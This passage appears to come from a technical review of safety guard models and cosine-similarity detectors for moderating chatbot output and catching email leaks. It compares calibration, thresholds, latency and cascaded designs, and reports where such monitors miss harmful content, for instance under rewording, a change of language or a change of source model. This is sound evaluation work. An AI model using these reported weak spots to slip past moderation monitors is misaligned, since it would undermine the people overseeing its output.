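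Four guard models from 2024 were better calibrated than the general-purpose models on the same items, with an average ECE of about 13% compared with about 20%. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. The general-purpose models were older open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

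Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven benchmarks. The table shows five of the guards.

| Guard | Year | Average ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
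| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Forecasting 50% for every text would give a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Llama Guard 4 has a worse log loss than that but a much better Brier score, probably because it made a modest number of mistakes with almost complete confidence, which log loss penalizes severely. Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest ECE in the table, although on average it was the best of the thirteen guards at ranking unsafe texts.

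Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and takes the difference of the logarithms. This is a log-likelihood ratio, so an operator can combine it with their own base rate as in speaker verification, provided the estimate is accurate. Lek and colleagues assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts when they convert it to a probability.

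Small differences in ECE are a poor basis for choosing between moderation classifiers. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0% for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. Differences in binning or input format, for example, may explain the gap.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that a guard model's score can change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, and that training the model to give paraphrases similar scores also improved its calibration.

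*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate risk from the first few words of a response, so that a system can stop an unsafe answer before the model finishes it. Its calibration target comes from language models' output distributions rather than from reviewers' verdicts on finished answers.

### Thresholds across platforms and languages

A moderation classifier can rank texts well on a new dataset and still have its threshold in the wrong place. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses, ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.91 out of 1 for ranking, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, but its F1 score at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, its ranking was worse, at 0.83, but its F1 score at the same threshold was 0.71. A platform that adopted 0.5 because it worked on prompts like those in XSTest would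 miss most violations in responses like those in SafeRLHF.

A classifier's calibration depends on the source of the text, even when the task stays the same. When Liu and colleagues grouped a set of responses by the language model that wrote them, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across the groups. A platform that replaces its chatbot may therefore need to recalibrate its guard, even if the guard and the policy stay the same.

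Moving a threshold cannot correct a difference in policy. If a platform forbids something that the guard's developers left out of their definition of harm, the guard will probably not score it highly. The company's rule on customer records is an extreme case, because general safety categories don't cover which firms have signed an agreement.

A change of language can make a classifier's threshold unreliable, just as it can a cosine threshold, because both methods use the same embeddings. Ahmed and colleagues included 800 Bengali prompts in their test set but didn't report results for them separately, and Hu tested only English, so neither study shows whether one threshold works across languages.

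### Cost, speed and labels

In Reflex-Guard, computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds and logistic regression added less than 3. Including overheads, requests averaged about 53 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than 325. A cosine detector would save almost no time because it needs the same embedding. With 500 exemplars, it would do more arithmetic than logistic regression, computing 500 dot products instead of one.

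Ahmed and colleagues give 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, but they took this figure from earlier work on other hardware, so it shows that guard models are slower but not exactly by how much.

| | Cosine and Platt curve | Classifier on the embedding | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per text | about 35 ms | about 38 ms | about 255 ms for Llama Guard 2 |
| Labels needed | a few hundred for the curve | 694 to 26,000 in the studies above | none to start, some to recalibrate |
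| After a new kind of leak | add an exemplar, refit the curve | label examples and retrain | often retrain or replace |
| Explanation of an alert | the closest exemplar | 384 weights with no obvious meaning | sometimes a category of harm |

The cosine's main advantages are that it works from the first day with only a written rule, and that the officer can see which exemplar caused an alert. The classifier is the better choice once the company has enough labelled leaks and topic-matched permitted emails. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Akinrele and Gowda tested a plain cosine threshold, so their results don't show how much a classifier would improve on one.

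The calibration figures are also hard to compare. On datasets he had not used for fitting, Tacheny's calibrated cosines had an ECE close to the guard models' averages, but his target was human similarity ratings, which are much easier for a cosine to predict than harm.

### Cosine as a first stage

A company doesn't have to choose only one detector. It can compute a cosine for every email and send only those above a low threshold to a slower judge. If the first stage takes t₁, the judge takes t₂ and a share r of emails goes on to the judge, the average time per email is

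t₁ + r t₂

With 35 and 255 milliseconds, this beats using the judge alone as long as r is below about 86%.

In the earlier example, permitted emails have an average cosine of 0.60 and leaks have an average of 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 emails are leaks and the first stage passes on everything above 0.62. The judge then receives 945 leaks and about 34,100 permitted emails, and the average time falls to about 124 milliseconds. The results below assume the judge has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

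| | Judge alone | Cosine, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the judge reads | 100,000 | about 35,100 |
| Leaks caught | 950 | 898 |
| False alarms | 990 | 341 |
| Precision | 49% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the cosine. But the permitted emails that reach the judge are the ones that most resemble leaks, so the judge would probably raise more false alarms than calculated.

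The first stage also limits the system's recall, because the judge never receives the 55 leaks that score below 0.62. Frias's drift guard caught none of 56 changed instructions, so a judge placed behind it could not have caught any. A cosine score works as a first stage only if a low threshold catches nearly all violations, including reworded ones. The company has to check this on a random sample of the emails it releases.

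The judge's probabilities need their own calibration set, drawn from the emails that reach it. Leaks make up 2.7% of those emails but 1% of all emails, so a calibration map fitted to all emails would use the wrong base rate. The permitted emails that reach the judge would also be harder to classify than the average permitted email.

Akinrele and Gowda tested a two-stage system that used a trained classifier instead of cosine similarity. Logistic regression on the embedding classified the clear cases, and a fallback model with hand-written rules classified the uncertain ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system had lower recall than logistic regression alone on all four test sets. On prompts from the training sources, recall fell from 51% to 6%. The fallback was probably too weak, and mixing scores from two models can distort the ranking if the scores are on different scales. A capable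 language model as the second stage could do much better.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend sending prompts near the threshold to a person or a slower judge, but they did not test this. Hu tested a similar approach by setting aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident. This lowered the error rate from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half for the general-purpose model Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models, but its confidence scores were poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.
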